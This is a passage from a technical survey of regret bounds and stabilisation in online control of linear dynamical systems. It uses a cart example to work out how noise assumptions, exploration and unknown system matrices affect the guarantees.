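3. The weights multiply noise vectors, so a given change in the weights changes the state by an amount proportional to W.

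The slope of the cost as a function of the weights is therefore proportional to GW², and so is the regret of gradient descent. When A and B are known, the bound is of order GW²√T log T. This scaling is natural for a quadratic cost because doubling the noise doubles every state, which quadruples the cost of every controller, including the benchmark.

The same slope determines the learner's step size. Hazan and colleagues give a step size of order 1/(GW√T), although the argument above suggests W² in the denominator. The corresponding formula in Ito and Tsuchiya's *Online Control of Linear Systems with Unbounded and Degenerate Noise* (2024) contains the noise variance, which also scales with the square of the noise's size. The two formulas agree in units where W is 1.

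Those units are also the safest choice because Hazan and colleagues assume that W is at least 1. The assumption is valid because W is only an upper bound, but it can make the bound loose. For the cart with noise of standard deviation 0.01, the Gaussian W is about 0.06, and using 1 instead makes W² about 270 times too large. Rescaling the state, input and noise together leaves A and B unchanged, so the user can make W equal to 1 and then rescale the cost to match. In the original units, the exploratory inputs should be ±W instead of ±1 for the regret to scale as GW².

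When A and B are unknown, the learner works with reconstructed noise vectors, which can be much longer than the real ones. The proof bounds their norms by 2√n κ³W/γ, which is more than 100W for the cart. The regret bound for the control phase contains the square of this value.

*Improper Learning for Non-Stochastic Control* (Simchowitz, Singh and Hazan, 2020) instead uses R, the size of the largest output that the noise alone would cause if the learner added no input. A learner that knows the system can calculate this noise-only output exactly from past inputs and outputs. With the gain (−1, −1.5) built into the cart, constant noise of length W can produce an R of 20W, but if the noise reverses direction at every step, the state settles to a length of at most about 0.54W. So R can be far smaller than κW/γ when the noise mostly cancels. Regret scales with R² for a known system and with R^(8/3)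 for an unknown one.

### Noise that excites the system

Theorems for random noise often assume a lower bound on the noise too. Least squares works only if the state moves in every direction, and under a fixed gain only the noise makes it do so. Lale and colleagues therefore assume upper and lower bounds on the noise covariance. Faradonbeh and colleagues assume that its smallest eigenvalue is positive, and this eigenvalue appears in the denominator of their confidence set formula.

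Unlike W, the smallest eigenvalue is safe to understate. Overstating it makes the confidence set too small, and the set may then exclude the true system.

The cart fails this assumption if gusts change only its velocity, because the noise covariance is then singular. But a gust also changes the cart's position one step later. With noise of variance 1 in the velocity alone, the cart's state under the gain (−1, −1.5) has a variance between 3.5 and 4.0 in every direction, so least squares can learn the closed loop without difficulty. *Learning Linear Systems under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Yang and Shin, 2026) uses a better condition, which requires only that the noise reach every direction within a fixed number of steps. This condition is the controllability test with the noise in place of the input, and the cart passes it in two steps.

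Excitation also affects how fast regret grows when the costs change over time. *Logarithmic Regret for Online Control* (2019) proves regret of order (log T)⁷ for known A and B and strongly convex costs, meaning costs that curve upwards at least as much as some fixed quadratic. The proof needs random noise with a positive definite covariance. If the noise never points in some direction, the weights for that direction have no effect, so the cost is flat in those weights and gradient descent loses its faster rate.

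Simchowitz and colleagues use a semi-adversarial model, in which each noise vector is the sum of an arbitrary part, such as a steady wind, and an independent random part whose covariance is at least σ²I.

| System | Arbitrary noise, convex costs | Arbitrary plus random noise, strongly convex costs |
|---|---|---|
| A and B known | √T | A power of log T |
| A and B unknown | T^(2/3) | √T |

These rates omit logarithmic factors. The noise does not always need a random part, since *Logarithmic Regret for Adversarial Online Control* (2020) proves logarithmic regret for arbitrary noise when the costs are quadratic and the system is known.

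For random noise, Ito and Tsuchiya drop the full-rank condition by rotating the state so that the noise affects only some coordinates, then removing the weights that have no effect. Their regret is of order (log T)^5.5 for known systems and strongly convex costs. But as they point out, (log T)^5.5 is larger than T until T reaches about 2.7 million, which is three days of running the cart.

### Regret under heavy tails

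Faradonbeh and colleagues show that an optimistic learner can keep a √T rate under sub-Weibull noise. Their regret bound is of order

√T · (log(1/δ))^(1/2+2/α),

with further factors of log T. At δ = 0.01, the second factor is about 10 for α = 2, 45 for α = 1 and nearly 1,000 for α = 1/2. The number of steps the learner needs for a reliable estimate grows with the fourth power of the largest noise coordinate. Over a million steps, this makes the requirement for Laplace noise about 21 times that for Gaussian noise of the same variance. Heavy tails of this kind therefore leave the rate in T almost unchanged but can make the constants much worse.

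Ito and Tsuchiya assume only that the noise is independent from step to step, with mean zero and finite variance. They analyse the learner from *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances*, whose original regret bound goes to infinity as W does. Since no fixed radius contains the state, they require the slope of the cost at every point to be at most proportional to the distance from the origin, as it is for a quadratic. The proof then needs only the average squared state, not the largest squared state. The expected regret is of order √T (log T)^2.25, with the noise variance in place of W².

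This result requires the learner to know A and B, and Ito and Tsuchiya leave unknown systems to future work. The learner's gradient steps use the expected cost, so it must also know the noise covariance if the cost is quadratic, and more about the noise distribution for other costs.

The guarantee also concerns the average over many runs. Student's t noise with three degrees of freedom has finite variance, but its squares have infinite variance, so even the optimal controller's total cost differs from T·J* by order T^(2/3). No learner could therefore keep its average-cost regret within order √T with high probability.

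For unknown stable systems whose noise has a finite p-th moment for some p > 2, Yang and Shin recently proved a least squares error bound that shrinks like T^(−1/2+1/p), apart from logarithmic factors. To halve the guaranteed error, the learner needs 4 times as much data with light tails, 16 times as much with p = 4, and 64 times as much with p = 3. Their simulations with Student's t and Pareto noise show the ordinary 1/√T rate, so the slowdown may come from the proof rather than the noise. The bound also grows with a power of 1/δ, where δ is the failure probability, instead of with its logarithm.

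Other estimators limit the influence of outliers. Huber regression penalises small residuals by their square and large ones only in proportion to their size, so one violent gust can't dominate the fit. *Heavy-Tailed Linear Bandits* (2025) gives a version that processes each data point only once and proposes it for adaptive control, but proves no theorem about control.

On the optimisation side, *Online Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails* (2025) shows that existing simple algorithms can achieve regret of order GD√T + σDT^(1/p) when the gradients have a finite p-th moment, where D is the diameter of the decision set. For a quadratic control cost, the gradient contains squared noise, so noise with three finite moments would give p = 1.5 and regret of order T^(2/3). Combining such results into a regret theorem for unknown A and B appears to be an open problem.

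### Estimating W from recorded data

An engineer with recorded runs and estimates Â and B̂ can compute the residuals

x(t+1) − Âx(t) − B̂u(t) = w(t) + (A−Â)x(t) + (B−B̂)u(t).

Each residual contains both noise and model error, so the largest residual can be longer or shorter than the largest noise vector. If the theorem's noise term includes model error, W must bound the two together.

The largest residual is a poor choice for W even if the model is exact. If the noise vectors are independent and follow the same continuous distribution, the longest one across the record and a future run is equally likely to occur at any step. With 10,000 recorded steps and a future run of a million, there is a 99% chance that the run contains a longer noise vector than any on record. To be 99% sure that it doesn't, the engineer would need a record 99 times as long as the run.

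Extrapolating from the residuals requires an assumption about the tails of the noise distribution. For Gaussian noise with two coordinates, the engineer can estimate σ from the residuals, often to within 1%, and use W = 6.07σ for a million steps. But Gaussian noise exceeds this W with probability 10⁻⁸ per step, and a record of 10,000 steps contains no evidence about events that rare. A physical limit, such as the strongest gust the site allows, is more trustworthy where one exists.

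Setting W slightly too low has a limited effect on the state bound. If a single gust has length 5W, the extra 4W adds at most 4κW, so the cart's bound rises from 36W to 47W and the effect then fades. However, the theorem no longer applies to that run, and a learner that clips its noise estimates will underestimate the gust. If W is too high, the regret bound grows with W², so a tenfold overestimate makes it 100 times larger. The smaller step size also makes the learner adapt more slowly.

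### What a correct hard bound makes possible

Unlike least squares, set-membership estimation uses a hard limit on the noise. After each step, it discards every model that would require a noise vector outside the allowed set, so it never discards the true system if the bound is correct.

Suppose the cart's A is known and the learner is estimating the motor strength b, which is 0.1. It applies forces of ±1 newton, chosen by coin toss, and the velocity noise is uniform between −W and W. Each step rules out some values of b. After 10,000 steps, the remaining interval has an average width of about 0.0004W, while the least-squares estimate has a standard error of 0.0058W. The interval shrinks like 1/T because its ends depend on the most extreme noise values, and the extremes of uniform noise approach ±W at that rate. The least-squares estimate averages the noise, so its error shrinks only like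 1/√T.

*Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proves the 1/T rate for linear systems, up to logarithmic factors. The noise must be random and come close to its bound in every coordinate with reasonable probability. The method does not converge under Gaussian noise. Its error bound grows faster with the number of states and inputs than that of least squares, although simulations did not show such a large effect. In simulations of a linearised Boeing 747, set-membership estimation gave smaller sets than the 90% confidence regions of least squares.

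The drawback is that the method is sensitive to W. In the motor example, if the bound is 10% too high, the interval stays at least 0.2W wide no matter how much data arrives. If the bound is 1% too low, the method typically excludes the true b after about 100 steps, but the interval becomes empty only after about 200. Between those points, the learner has a precise but wrong estimate and no indication of the error.

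Li and colleagues also show how to learn the bound. They fit the model that minimizes the largest residual and use that residual as an estimate, which never exceeds the true bound. Adding a margin that shrinks like 1/T makes the estimate an upper bound with high probability and keeps the 1/T rate. The margin depends on constants of the system and the noise, so the method still requires prior knowledge.

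Their theorem assumes the same bound for every coordinate, which is a poor fit for the cart if its velocity noise is much larger than its position noise. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems* (Xu and Li, 2024) extends the rates to general convex sets. *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (2026) extends them to a class of nonlinear systems but does not cover learning the bound.

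When the noise is arbitrary, set-membership estimation can at least avoid converging to a wrong value. In the earlier scalar example, where the noise is always 1, least squares converges to 0.875 instead of the true coefficient, 0.5. With the input coefficient known and W = 1, set-membership estimation narrows the range to between 0.5 and about 1.0, and no further. This range is wide, but it contains the true coefficient, so a controller that is safe for every coefficient in it is safe for the true system.

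Li and colleagues apply their rates to robust control, where a controller designed for the worst model in the set has a relative excess cost of order 1/T after T steps of data. They leave the analysis of regret to future work. Simchowitz and Foster's √T lower bound assumes Gaussian noise, so it does not rule out lower regret for a learner that knows a hard bound on the noise.

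## Starting without a controller known to stabilise the system

Even if the bounds on the matrices and the noise are correct, a learner can lose control of an unstable system before it has learned anything useful. Many theorems, including those of Mania, Simchowitz and Foster, and Hazan and their colleagues, avoid this by giving the learner a stabilising gain at the start. The assumption is still common. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026), for example, starts from a good initial guess of the system and suggests a separate warm-up scheme for learners that have none.

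### What the given gain does in the proofs

Suppose that K stabilises the system. The learner sets u = Kx + v and chooses only v, so that

x(t+1) = (A+BK) x(t) + B v(t) + w(t).

Setting u = Kx + v gives a new linear system with input v, whose matrix A+BK is stable. The effects of past disturbances decay, a bounded v keeps the state bounded, and the learner can inject random inputs for as long as it needs to. The new problem is equivalent to the old one as long as the cost is rewritten in terms of v, because a gain K′ in the new system is the gain K+K′ in the old one.

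Suppose the learner explores by pushing the cart with random forces of ±1 newton. After 10,000 steps, the standard deviation of the cart's position is about 5.8 kilometres without feedback and about 20 centimetres with feedback K = (−1, −1.5).

Even a learner that is given an initial gain can have high regret if that gain is poor. Lale and colleagues point out that Simchowitz and Foster's learner keeps its initial gain for a long time while it explores. This adds a large constant to the regret, which they consider unacceptable in applications such as medicine.

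### When engineers have a stabilising gain

If a system is stable without control, K = 0 already stabilises it. Other systems already run under a hand-tuned controller, and the learner only has to improve on it. By the preservation lemma, a gain designed for an approximate model can also stabilise the true system, and *Controller Identifiability* starts from such a gain.

Fisher and Annaswamy object that having such a gain implies either that the machine is stable without control or that the engineer has "very good prior knowledge" of its parameters. The objection is too strong for the cart, where the hand-picked gain works for a wide range of motor strengths if the motor pushes in the right direction. It is fairer for very unstable machines. In the scalar system x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t), the gain −g stabilises only if a is within 1 of g. If a is about 1.2, a rough guess is enough, but if a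 is about 20, the engineer must know it to within 5%.

### The algorithm of Chen and Hazan

Chen and Hazan's learner doesn't need a gain known to stabilise the system, but it does need T, β, k and κc as inputs. The noise can be arbitrary as long as each noise vector has norm at most 1.

1. Every k+1 steps, the learner applies one very large push to a single input, and it applies no input in between. The push to input number i has size λ^(t−1)/ε₀^i, where λ = 8β and ε₀ is a tiny number computed from k, κc, β and the dimensions. Each push is therefore far larger than everything that came before it.
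2. After a push, the state is almost entirely the response to that push. Dividing the following states by the size of the push gives one column each of B, AB, …, AᵏB. The noise and the earlier pushes contribute errors of order ε₀. The learner then solves for A, which controllability makes unique, as in the method of Hazan and colleagues. It does not need to average, because the push is so much larger than the noise.
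3. The learner computes a gain K̂ from the estimates by solving a semidefinite program.
4. It applies K̂ until the state, which the pushes have made enormous, has shrunk to a moderate size.
5. It passes K̂ to an ordinary online control algorithm that needs a stabilising gain.

A semidefinite program is an optimisation problem over matrices with no negative eigenvalues, and standard software solves it efficiently. Here the unknown is Σ, the long-run covariance of state and input together under noise of variance 1. Its blocks Σxx and Σxu must satisfy

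Σxx = [Â B̂] Σ [Â B̂]ᵀ + I, with tr(Σ) ≤ ν,

and the gain is K̂ = Σxuᵀ Σxx⁻¹. The first condition requires the covariance to be consistent with the estimated model. The second limits how large the state and input can be on average, so any solution gives a gain with κ = √ν and γ = 1/(2ν) on that model. The proof uses the preservation lemma twice, first to show that the estimated model has a solution and then to show that K̂ also stabilises the true system.

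With high probability, the regret is at most

2^O(L log L) + a polynomial in L and the new closed loop's constants, times T^(2/3),

up to logarithmic factors. For strongly convex costs, √T replaces T^(2/3). The system size L is the sum k·d_u + d_x + G + β + κc, where d_u and d_x are the numbers of inputs and states and G limits the slope of the cost.

Adding such different quantities together in L makes the bound look worse than it is. For the cart with k = 2, L is at least 20,000, and nearly all of that comes from κc. But in the proof's explicit formula for the start-up cost, κc appears only as κc²⁵, and only the product k·d_u appears in an exponent. For the cart, that formula gives about 10²⁰⁶, which is still far too large to be useful.

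### The first push for the cart

The cart has one input, so the learner pushes once and then measures three states. Take k = 2, κc ≈ 20,000 and β ≈ 1.05. The algorithm first bounds the cost of driving a unit state to the origin by

C = 3 κc² k² β^(6k) ≈ 9 × 10⁹.

From C it computes that the estimates of A and B must be accurate to about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁸. This requires ε₀ to be about 5 × 10⁻⁷⁹, so the first push is 1/ε₀, or about 2 × 10⁷⁸ newtons.

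Measuring force in tens of newtons reduces this to about 2 × 10⁵⁴ newtons. Increasing k helped with Hazan and colleagues' method, but it doesn't help here because the formula contains λ^(3k). With k = 50, the push is about 10²²⁶ newtons.

In the decay phase, the learner must hold K̂ for about 10²⁶ years, because the proof guarantees it a margin of only about 3 × 10⁻³³ in the original units. A gain with the margin of the hand-picked one would shrink the same state in about four minutes.

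Most of this comes from applying one worst-case bound after another. If the cart starts at rest at the origin and no noise vector is longer than 0.06, putting the cart's own numbers into the proof's perturbation argument shows that a push of about 1,300 newtons determines A to within 0.04. Even that push sends a one-kilogram cart off at 130 metres per second, so the cart leaves a five-metre rail within two steps. Applying small random forces over a longer time is a much better way to learn about this cart.

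Chen and Hazan leave open whether a learner can achieve their regret bound without inputs that are exponential in the system's parameters. For the worst systems it probably cannot, since the state becomes exponentially large whatever the learner does, and only an input of similar size can bring it back. For systems like the cart, such inputs don't seem necessary.

### Why ignorance alone can be exponentially expensive

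Chen and Hazan also prove that some start-up cost of this kind is unavoidable. The hard systems in their proof have no noise, as many inputs as states, and B equal to the identity. They are perfectly controllable (k = 1 and κc = 1), and the gain K = −A brings any state to zero in one step. The cost is the squared length of the state plus the squared length of the input.

The difficulty is that A is random. Each of its d² entries is an independent Gaussian with variance 40/d, and with high probability its norm is at most 3√40, or about 19. The proof follows the part of the state that the learner cannot predict:

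1. After t steps, the learner knows how A acts on its past states. The proof also tells it how A acts on its past inputs. Together these vectors span at most 2t dimensions, which is at most a quarter of the space while t ≤ d/8.
2. Let h be the part of the current state outside the span of all earlier states and inputs. The learner has no information about Ah, which is a new Gaussian vector with variance 40‖h‖²/d in each coordinate.
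3. The learner chooses its input before it sees Ah. In the directions orthogonal to every state and input so far, including the current ones, the input contributes nothing. There are at least 3d/4 such directions, so the next unpredictable part has an expected squared length of at least 30‖h‖².
4. The proof needs only a factor of 2, which fails with probability at most exp(−d/25) at each step.

The squared length of the state is therefore at least 2^(d/8−1) after d/8 steps. For a 400-dimensional state, that is about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ after 50 steps. Randomising the inputs does not help, because a randomised learner is a random choice among deterministic learners, and each of them fails on almost every A.

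The hard systems are very unstable. For large d, the largest eigenvalue of their system matrices is about √40 ≈ 6.3 in absolute value, so an uncontrolled state grows about sixfold per step. A second construction, which applies only to deterministic learners, uses a matrix of norm at most 2 and makes the state's norm at least 2^(d−1) by step d.

Neither result shows that small systems are hard to stabilise. With d = 2, as for the cart, d/8 is less than one step, so the first theorem is vacuous.

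### Random exploration and minimum holding times

For random noise, Lale and colleagues use much smaller inputs. Their learner needs κ, γ and S, but it requires the system only to be stabilisable. It adds two things to the 2011 algorithm.

For the first T_w steps, the learner adds Gaussian noise to its input in every direction, with 2κ² times the variance of the system's noise. For the cart, with κ = 3.2 and system noise of standard deviation 0.01, the exploratory force has a standard deviation of about 0.045 newtons.

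The learner also keeps each gain for a dwell time of at least

H₀ = (2/γ) log(2√2 κ)

steps, and changes it only if the determinant of V has doubled as well. Once the estimates are good enough, every chosen gain is strongly stable on the true system with constants √2κ and γ/2. Over H₀ steps, the effect of the starting state then shrinks by at least a factor of 2, whatever gain came before. For the cart, H₀ is about 60 steps, or six seconds.

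The estimates are good enough when their error is below a threshold that contains 1/(54D⁵), where D is the bound on the Riccati solution given earlier. For the cart, D is about 1,600, so the threshold is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. At the noise level above, reducing the error to that threshold would take more than 10³⁶ steps.

Lale and colleagues used much shorter exploration phases in their simulations, between 20 and 55 steps. They tested four systems with noise of variance 1, running each algorithm 200 times for 200 steps from the origin. The baselines were the 2011 optimistic algorithm and two certainty-equivalent learners, one adding noise of fixed size to its inputs and the other adding decaying noise. The table gives the average regret.

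| System | Lale and colleagues | 2011 algorithm | Fixed noise | Decaying noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three weakly coupled, slightly unstable states | 1.5 × 10⁴ | 6.2 × 10¹⁰ | 3.7 × 10¹⁰ | 4.6 × 10⁴ |
| Boeing 747 in level flight, linearised | 1.3 × 10⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁸ | 4.8 × 10⁴ | 2.9 × 10⁴ |
| Drone moving in a plane | 1.5 × 10⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁵ |
| Stabilisable but not controllable system | 1.7 × 10⁶ | 5.2 × 10¹² | Diverged | 1.6 × 10⁷ |

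The drone is the most similar to the cart, since its motion in each of its two directions follows the cart model with half-second steps. The new algorithm has about half the regret of the best baseline on the drone, and the largest state in a run averages 85 instead of 126.

A few very bad runs explain the large averages. On the first system, the learner with fixed noise has an average regret of only 2.1 × 10⁴ in its best 90% of runs, so at most one run in ten accounts for nearly all of its overall average of 3.7 × 10¹⁰. In its best half of runs, it does better than the learner with decaying noise. The new algorithm's main advantage is that it avoids such failures, although in the worst 5% of the Boeing runs its largest states are about the same size as those of the certainty-equivalent learners.

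These results are encouraging but weak evidence for the theorem. Lale and colleagues tuned the exploration phase, the holding time and the noise separately for each system. They also gave every algorithm the true error of its estimates instead of a computed bound, and a user with an unknown system would not know that error. They left out Chen and Hazan's algorithm because its inputs would reach about 10²⁸ on the first system.

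### How a polynomial bound fits with an exponential one

Lale and colleagues state a regret bound of order √T that depends only polynomially on the numbers of states n and inputs d. This seems to contradict the exponential lower bound, but the proof has two terms:

(n+d)^(n+d) T_w + poly(n, d) √(T−T_w).

The theorem holds when T is large enough for the second term to dominate. The exponential start-up term remains, with the same form as Chen and Hazan's 2^O(L log L). The theorem improves on the 2011 one because the exponential factor no longer multiplies √T.

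| Result | Cost that does not grow with T | Cost that grows with T |
|---|---|---|
| Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári, upper bound | | (n+d)^(n+d) √T |
| Lale and colleagues, upper bound | (n+d)^(n+d) T_w | poly(n, d) √T |
| Chen and Hazan, upper bound | 2^O(L log L) | poly · T^(2/3) or poly · √T |
| Chen and Hazan, lower bound | 2^Ω(L) on some systems | |
| Tsiamis and colleagues, lower bound | | Exponential × √T on some chains |

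The lower bound still holds with the random noise in the setting of Lale and colleagues. In Chen and Hazan's hard systems B is the identity, so a learner could create the same noise by adding it to its inputs. If noise let a learner beat the bound, the learner could also beat it on the noiseless system by adding noise, which is impossible because the bound covers randomised learners.

The polynomial factor in front of √T is compatible with the lower bound that Tsiamis and colleagues proved for chains of states. The factor is polynomial only in n and d, with κ, γ and S treated as constants, and on those chains some of these constants must grow exponentially with the chain's length. A user therefore has to put the actual constants into the bound before concluding that it is polynomial for a family of systems.

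### Stabilising from a single run

In *Finite Time Adaptive Stabilization of LQ Systems*, Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis (2018) have the learner draw a few gains from a Gaussian distribution, apply each for a while and estimate each closed loop by least squares. For the cart, two gains L₁ and L₂ are enough, because A+BL₁ and A+BL₂ together determine A and B. The paper makes the same assumptions about the system and the noise as their regret analysis.

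Least squares can fail on an unstable system if several unstable modes grow at exactly the same rate, because the data then never separate them. The paper proves that a random gain avoids this problem with probability one.

The state becomes large while the learner gathers information. A random gain stabilises the cart only about 23% of the time, and the gain (1, 1) makes the state grow by a factor of about three million in ten seconds. Lale and colleagues criticise the method for having no cost analysis. Faradonbeh and colleagues say that the user needs no bounds on A and B, but their formula for how long to hold each gain contains constants of the unknown system, which is a problem in practice. The follow-up, *Randomized Algorithms for Data-Driven Stabilization of Stochastic Linear Systems* (2019), compares the stabilisation times of two randomised algorithms in simulations.

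Another way to limit the growth is to learn only the unstable part of the system. Zhang, Nakahira and Qu (2024), in *Learning to Stabilize Unknown LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory*, consider systems in which only some directions of the state space are unstable. Their learner first applies no input. The state's components along the unstable directions grow and soon dominate, so the learner can find those directions from the leading singular vectors of the recorded states. It then estimates how the state moves within those directions, tests each input in turn to see its effect there, and designs a gain for that small subsystem. It applies this gain only once every few steps so that the stable part has time to settle.

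If the number of inputs is at most proportional to k, the state stays below 2^O(k), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, instead of 2^O(n). A constant that measures how well separated the unstable eigenvalues are can add a term of order k² to the exponent. In simulations with 128 states, four of them unstable, the learner stabilised the system in far fewer steps than Chen and Hazan's algorithm, which must wait at least as many steps as there are states. Over 128 steps, a mode that grows by 10% per step grows by a factor of about 200,000.

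This is consistent with the lower bound because, for large d, about 39 in 40 eigenvalues of Chen and Hazan's random matrix lie outside the unit circle, so k is nearly n. The theorem by Zhang and colleagues does not apply to the cart, because it requires distinct eigenvalues, none of absolute value 1, and the cart's two eigenvalues are both 1. *Stabilizing Linear Systems under Partial Observability* (2025) also stabilises only the unstable component and suggests using the resulting controller as the initial gain that other algorithms require.

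A system with few unstable directions can still be hard to stabilise. *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (2023) answers the question that Tsiamis and colleagues left open about noise that reaches every state. It describes systems that are easy to identify, because the noise excites every mode, but still need exponentially many samples to stabilise. Each has a similar system that produces similar data, and no single gain stabilises both. A small error in the estimated matrices can therefore make the learner choose a gain that fails.

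### Using other knowledge instead of a gain

If the machine can be stopped and restarted, the growth of the state matters much less. *Finite Sample Analyses for Continuous-time Linear Systems* (2025) calls a single run infeasible for general systems without a known stabilising controller, because the state may diverge too quickly. It uses many runs of at most ten samples each, and the estimation error shrinks like one over the square root of the number of runs. Someone would have to put the cart back in the middle of the rail after each second of driving. *Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* (2025) combines repeated runs with controlling only the unstable directions. The method needs more data when a stable mode is close to instability.

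Fisher and Annaswamy replace the gain with the stable reference model described earlier. Their learner corrects its estimates at every step, and the state stays bounded even if the learner never explores. This is useful on machines whose actuators or safety limits rule out large random inputs. Their theorem requires that the input could cancel every difference between the system and the reference model. Sampling a continuous-time system usually violates this condition slightly. With time step Δt, the differences that the input can cancel are of order Δt, and the others are of order Δt². The theorem does not cover systems that violate the condition, even slightly.

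*Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control* (Sun and Jadbabaie, 2026) assumes that the true system is one of N known models, each with its own stabilising controller. A controller that stabilises one model may destabilise the others. The learner applies one controller at a time for a fixed number of steps and gives it a point only if the data fit its model and the state does not grow in a way that the model does not predict. It then picks the next controller with a rule from bandit problems, which favours controllers with high average scores and those it has rarely tried. The learner identifies the right controller in a number of steps proportional to N log² N.

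The learner tries every controller once before it repeats any, so if most of them are destabilising, the state can grow exponentially with N. This growth is tolerable when the list is short. If the only unknown about the cart is which way the motor pushes, the list has two gains, (−1, −1.5) and (1, 1.5). The wrong one makes the state grow by at most 20% per step, so in two seconds a typical state of length 0.05 grows to about 2, which fits on a five-metre rail. The theorem requires the true model to be on the list, so it does not cover a cart with an unlisted mass, although the right gain would probably stabilise that cart too.

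## Computing the regret bound and the shortest useful horizon

A machine can satisfy every assumption of a regret theorem even though the bound exceeds any cost the machine could accumulate in its lifetime. To check whether the bound is useful, an engineer has to substitute the machine's constants into it and find the shortest horizon T at which it guarantees something. The theorem of Hazan and colleagues for unknown A and B is a good main example because it allows arbitrary noise and nearly all of its constants are explicit in the proof.

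### Three sources of regret

The theorem has four assumptions:

- No noise vector is longer than W, and the noise does not react to the inputs.
- The slope of the cost is at most GD wherever the state and the input have length at most D.
- The learner has a gain K that is (κ, γ)-strongly stable on the true system.
- The pair (A+BK, B) is (k, κ)-strongly controllable.

A single κ must bound the stability constants, the norms of A, B and K, and the controllability constant. κ, G and W must each be at least 1.

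The learner explores for T₀ steps with coin-toss inputs and estimates A and B. It then runs an online algorithm designed for known systems, with the estimates in place of the true matrices. It takes the noise to be whatever the estimates fail to predict,

ŵ(t) = x(t+1) − Âx(t) − B̂u(t).

Rearranging this gives x(t+1) = Âx(t) + B̂u(t) + ŵ(t). The learner's real states are therefore exactly those of the estimated system under the reconstructed noise, and its real cost is that of an algorithm that knows its system perfectly. This lets the proof split the regret into three parts:

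1. Exploration costs at most 16Gnκ⁸γ⁻²W² per step, where n is the number of inputs, for T₀ steps.
2. The online algorithm has regret of order √T log T on the estimated system, as it would on any known system.
3. The best benchmark gain has a different cost on the estimated system than on the true one. If the estimates of A and B are within ε of the truth, the difference is at most 8,000Gnκ²²γ⁻⁷W²ε per step, plus a constant.

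The exponent 2/3 comes from the first and third parts. Halving the error ε takes four times as much exploration, so the first part grows like 1/ε². The third part grows like Tε. The sum of the two is smallest when ε is proportional to T^(−1/3), and both are then of order T^(2/3).

With a fixed quadratic cost and random noise, the same reasoning gives a better rate. The cost is smooth in the gain and lowest at the optimal gain, so an error of ε in the gain raises the cost only by order ε². The sum is then 1/ε² + Tε², which is smallest at ε² = 1/√T and gives regret of order √T. Hazan and colleagues cannot use this argument because their third part compares the costs of one gain on two systems, and that difference is proportional to ε.

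### The length of the exploration phase

With m states and n inputs, and a probability δ of failure, the exploration phase lasts

T₀ = 10³ k m n² κ¹⁰ γ⁻² W² ε⁻² log(kmn/δ)

steps. The learner sets ε to T^(−1/3) or to 10⁻³κ⁻¹⁰γ², the accuracy that keeps the reconstructed noise bounded, whichever is smaller. Putting the second value into the formula gives a minimum that holds for every horizon:

T₀ ≥ 10⁹ k m n² κ³⁰ γ⁻⁶ W² log(kmn/δ).

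The table shows this minimum for W = 1, without the logarithm, for the scalar system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t) and for the cart with the gain (−1, −1.5).

| System | κ | γ | k | Exploration steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, optimal gain −0.79 | 1.2 | 0.59 | 1 | 5 × 10¹² |
| Scalar, gain −1.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| Cart, force in tens of newtons | 1.63 | 0.073 | 10 | 3 × 10²³ |
| The same cart, less distorting H | 1.32 | 0.043 | 11 | 10²² |
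| Cart, force in newtons | 29 | 0.073 | 50 | more than 10⁶¹ |

At δ = 0.01, the logarithm adds a factor of 4.6 for the scalar system and about 7.6 for the cart. At ten steps per second, the scalar system would need about 79,000 years of exploration with its optimal gain. The gain −1.2 cancels the state in one step and does better, but choosing it requires already knowing the coefficient.

Exploration time grows as the thirtieth power of κ, so raising κ by 20% multiplies it by 237. The force unit therefore matters a great deal for the cart. In newtons, the controllability constant is 29 even for large k, and κ must be at least that large, which makes exploration about 10³⁸ times longer than in tens of newtons. With k = 10 the factor would be 10⁵⁸. The fourth row uses the length (position)² + (position)(velocity) + (velocity)² in place of the one with the coefficient 1.5. This length shrinks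 more slowly but distorts less, which improves the result overall by a factor of more than 20.

The choice of unit also determines how hard the learner pushes the cart, because each push is ±1 unit of force. If force is measured in tens of newtons, the pushes are ±10 newtons. Under the gain (−1, −1.5), pushes this large move the cart about two metres from the centre on average, which is too much for a rail that runs five metres each way. If the noise vector is never longer than 0.06, rescaling the state and the input so that W equals 1 reduces the pushes to ±0.6 newtons.

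### When the bound starts to say something

The shortest useful horizon is longer than the minimum exploration time, because ε shrinks as T grows. Let c be the factor that multiplies ε⁻² in the formula for T₀. For long horizons the exploration phase lasts cT^(2/3) steps, so it ends before the run does only if T exceeds c³. This threshold is about 5 × 10¹⁴ steps for the scalar system at δ = 0.01, and about 3 × 10²⁷ for the cart, even with the less distorting H.

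Under a stricter test, a horizon is useful only once the bound on the average excess cost is smaller than the cost itself. For the scalar system, the first and third parts of the regret add up to about 3.3 × 10⁷ GW² T^(2/3), so their average per step falls below GW² only after about 3.5 × 10²² steps. If the cost is x² + u², G is about 2.8 and GW² already exceeds the optimal controller's average cost. The second part would lengthen the horizon further, but the paper does not specify its constants.

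These numbers come from the proof and indicate very little about how fast a controller learns. If the noise in the scalar system consists of independent tosses of ±1, the errors of the coin-toss estimates can be calculated directly. The error in the coefficient 1.2 has a standard deviation of about 1.9/√T₀, so the learner reaches the accuracy the proof requires, 5.7 × 10⁻⁵, with 99% confidence after about 7 billion steps. The formula gives about 3,500 times as many.

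Even 7 billion steps is far more than good control needs. If both coefficients are wrong by 0.05, the optimal gain for the wrong model has a control cost less than 1% above the true optimum. The learner reaches that accuracy in about 9,400 steps, or 16 minutes. The accuracy condition accounts for most of the gap between 16 minutes and 79,000 years, and the loose estimate of how quickly the errors shrink accounts for the rest.

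### A bound that depends on P instead of κ and γ

For random noise, Simchowitz and Foster replace κ, γ and the controllability constant with one quantity, the norm of the Riccati solution P. They assume that the noise has identity covariance, R is the identity and Q is at least the identity.

The proof moves in a straight line from the true matrices to the estimated ones, with a parameter s that runs from 0 to 1, and follows the Riccati solution P(s) along the way. Differentiating the Riccati equation shows that

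‖P′(s)‖ ≤ 4ε ‖P(s)‖³.

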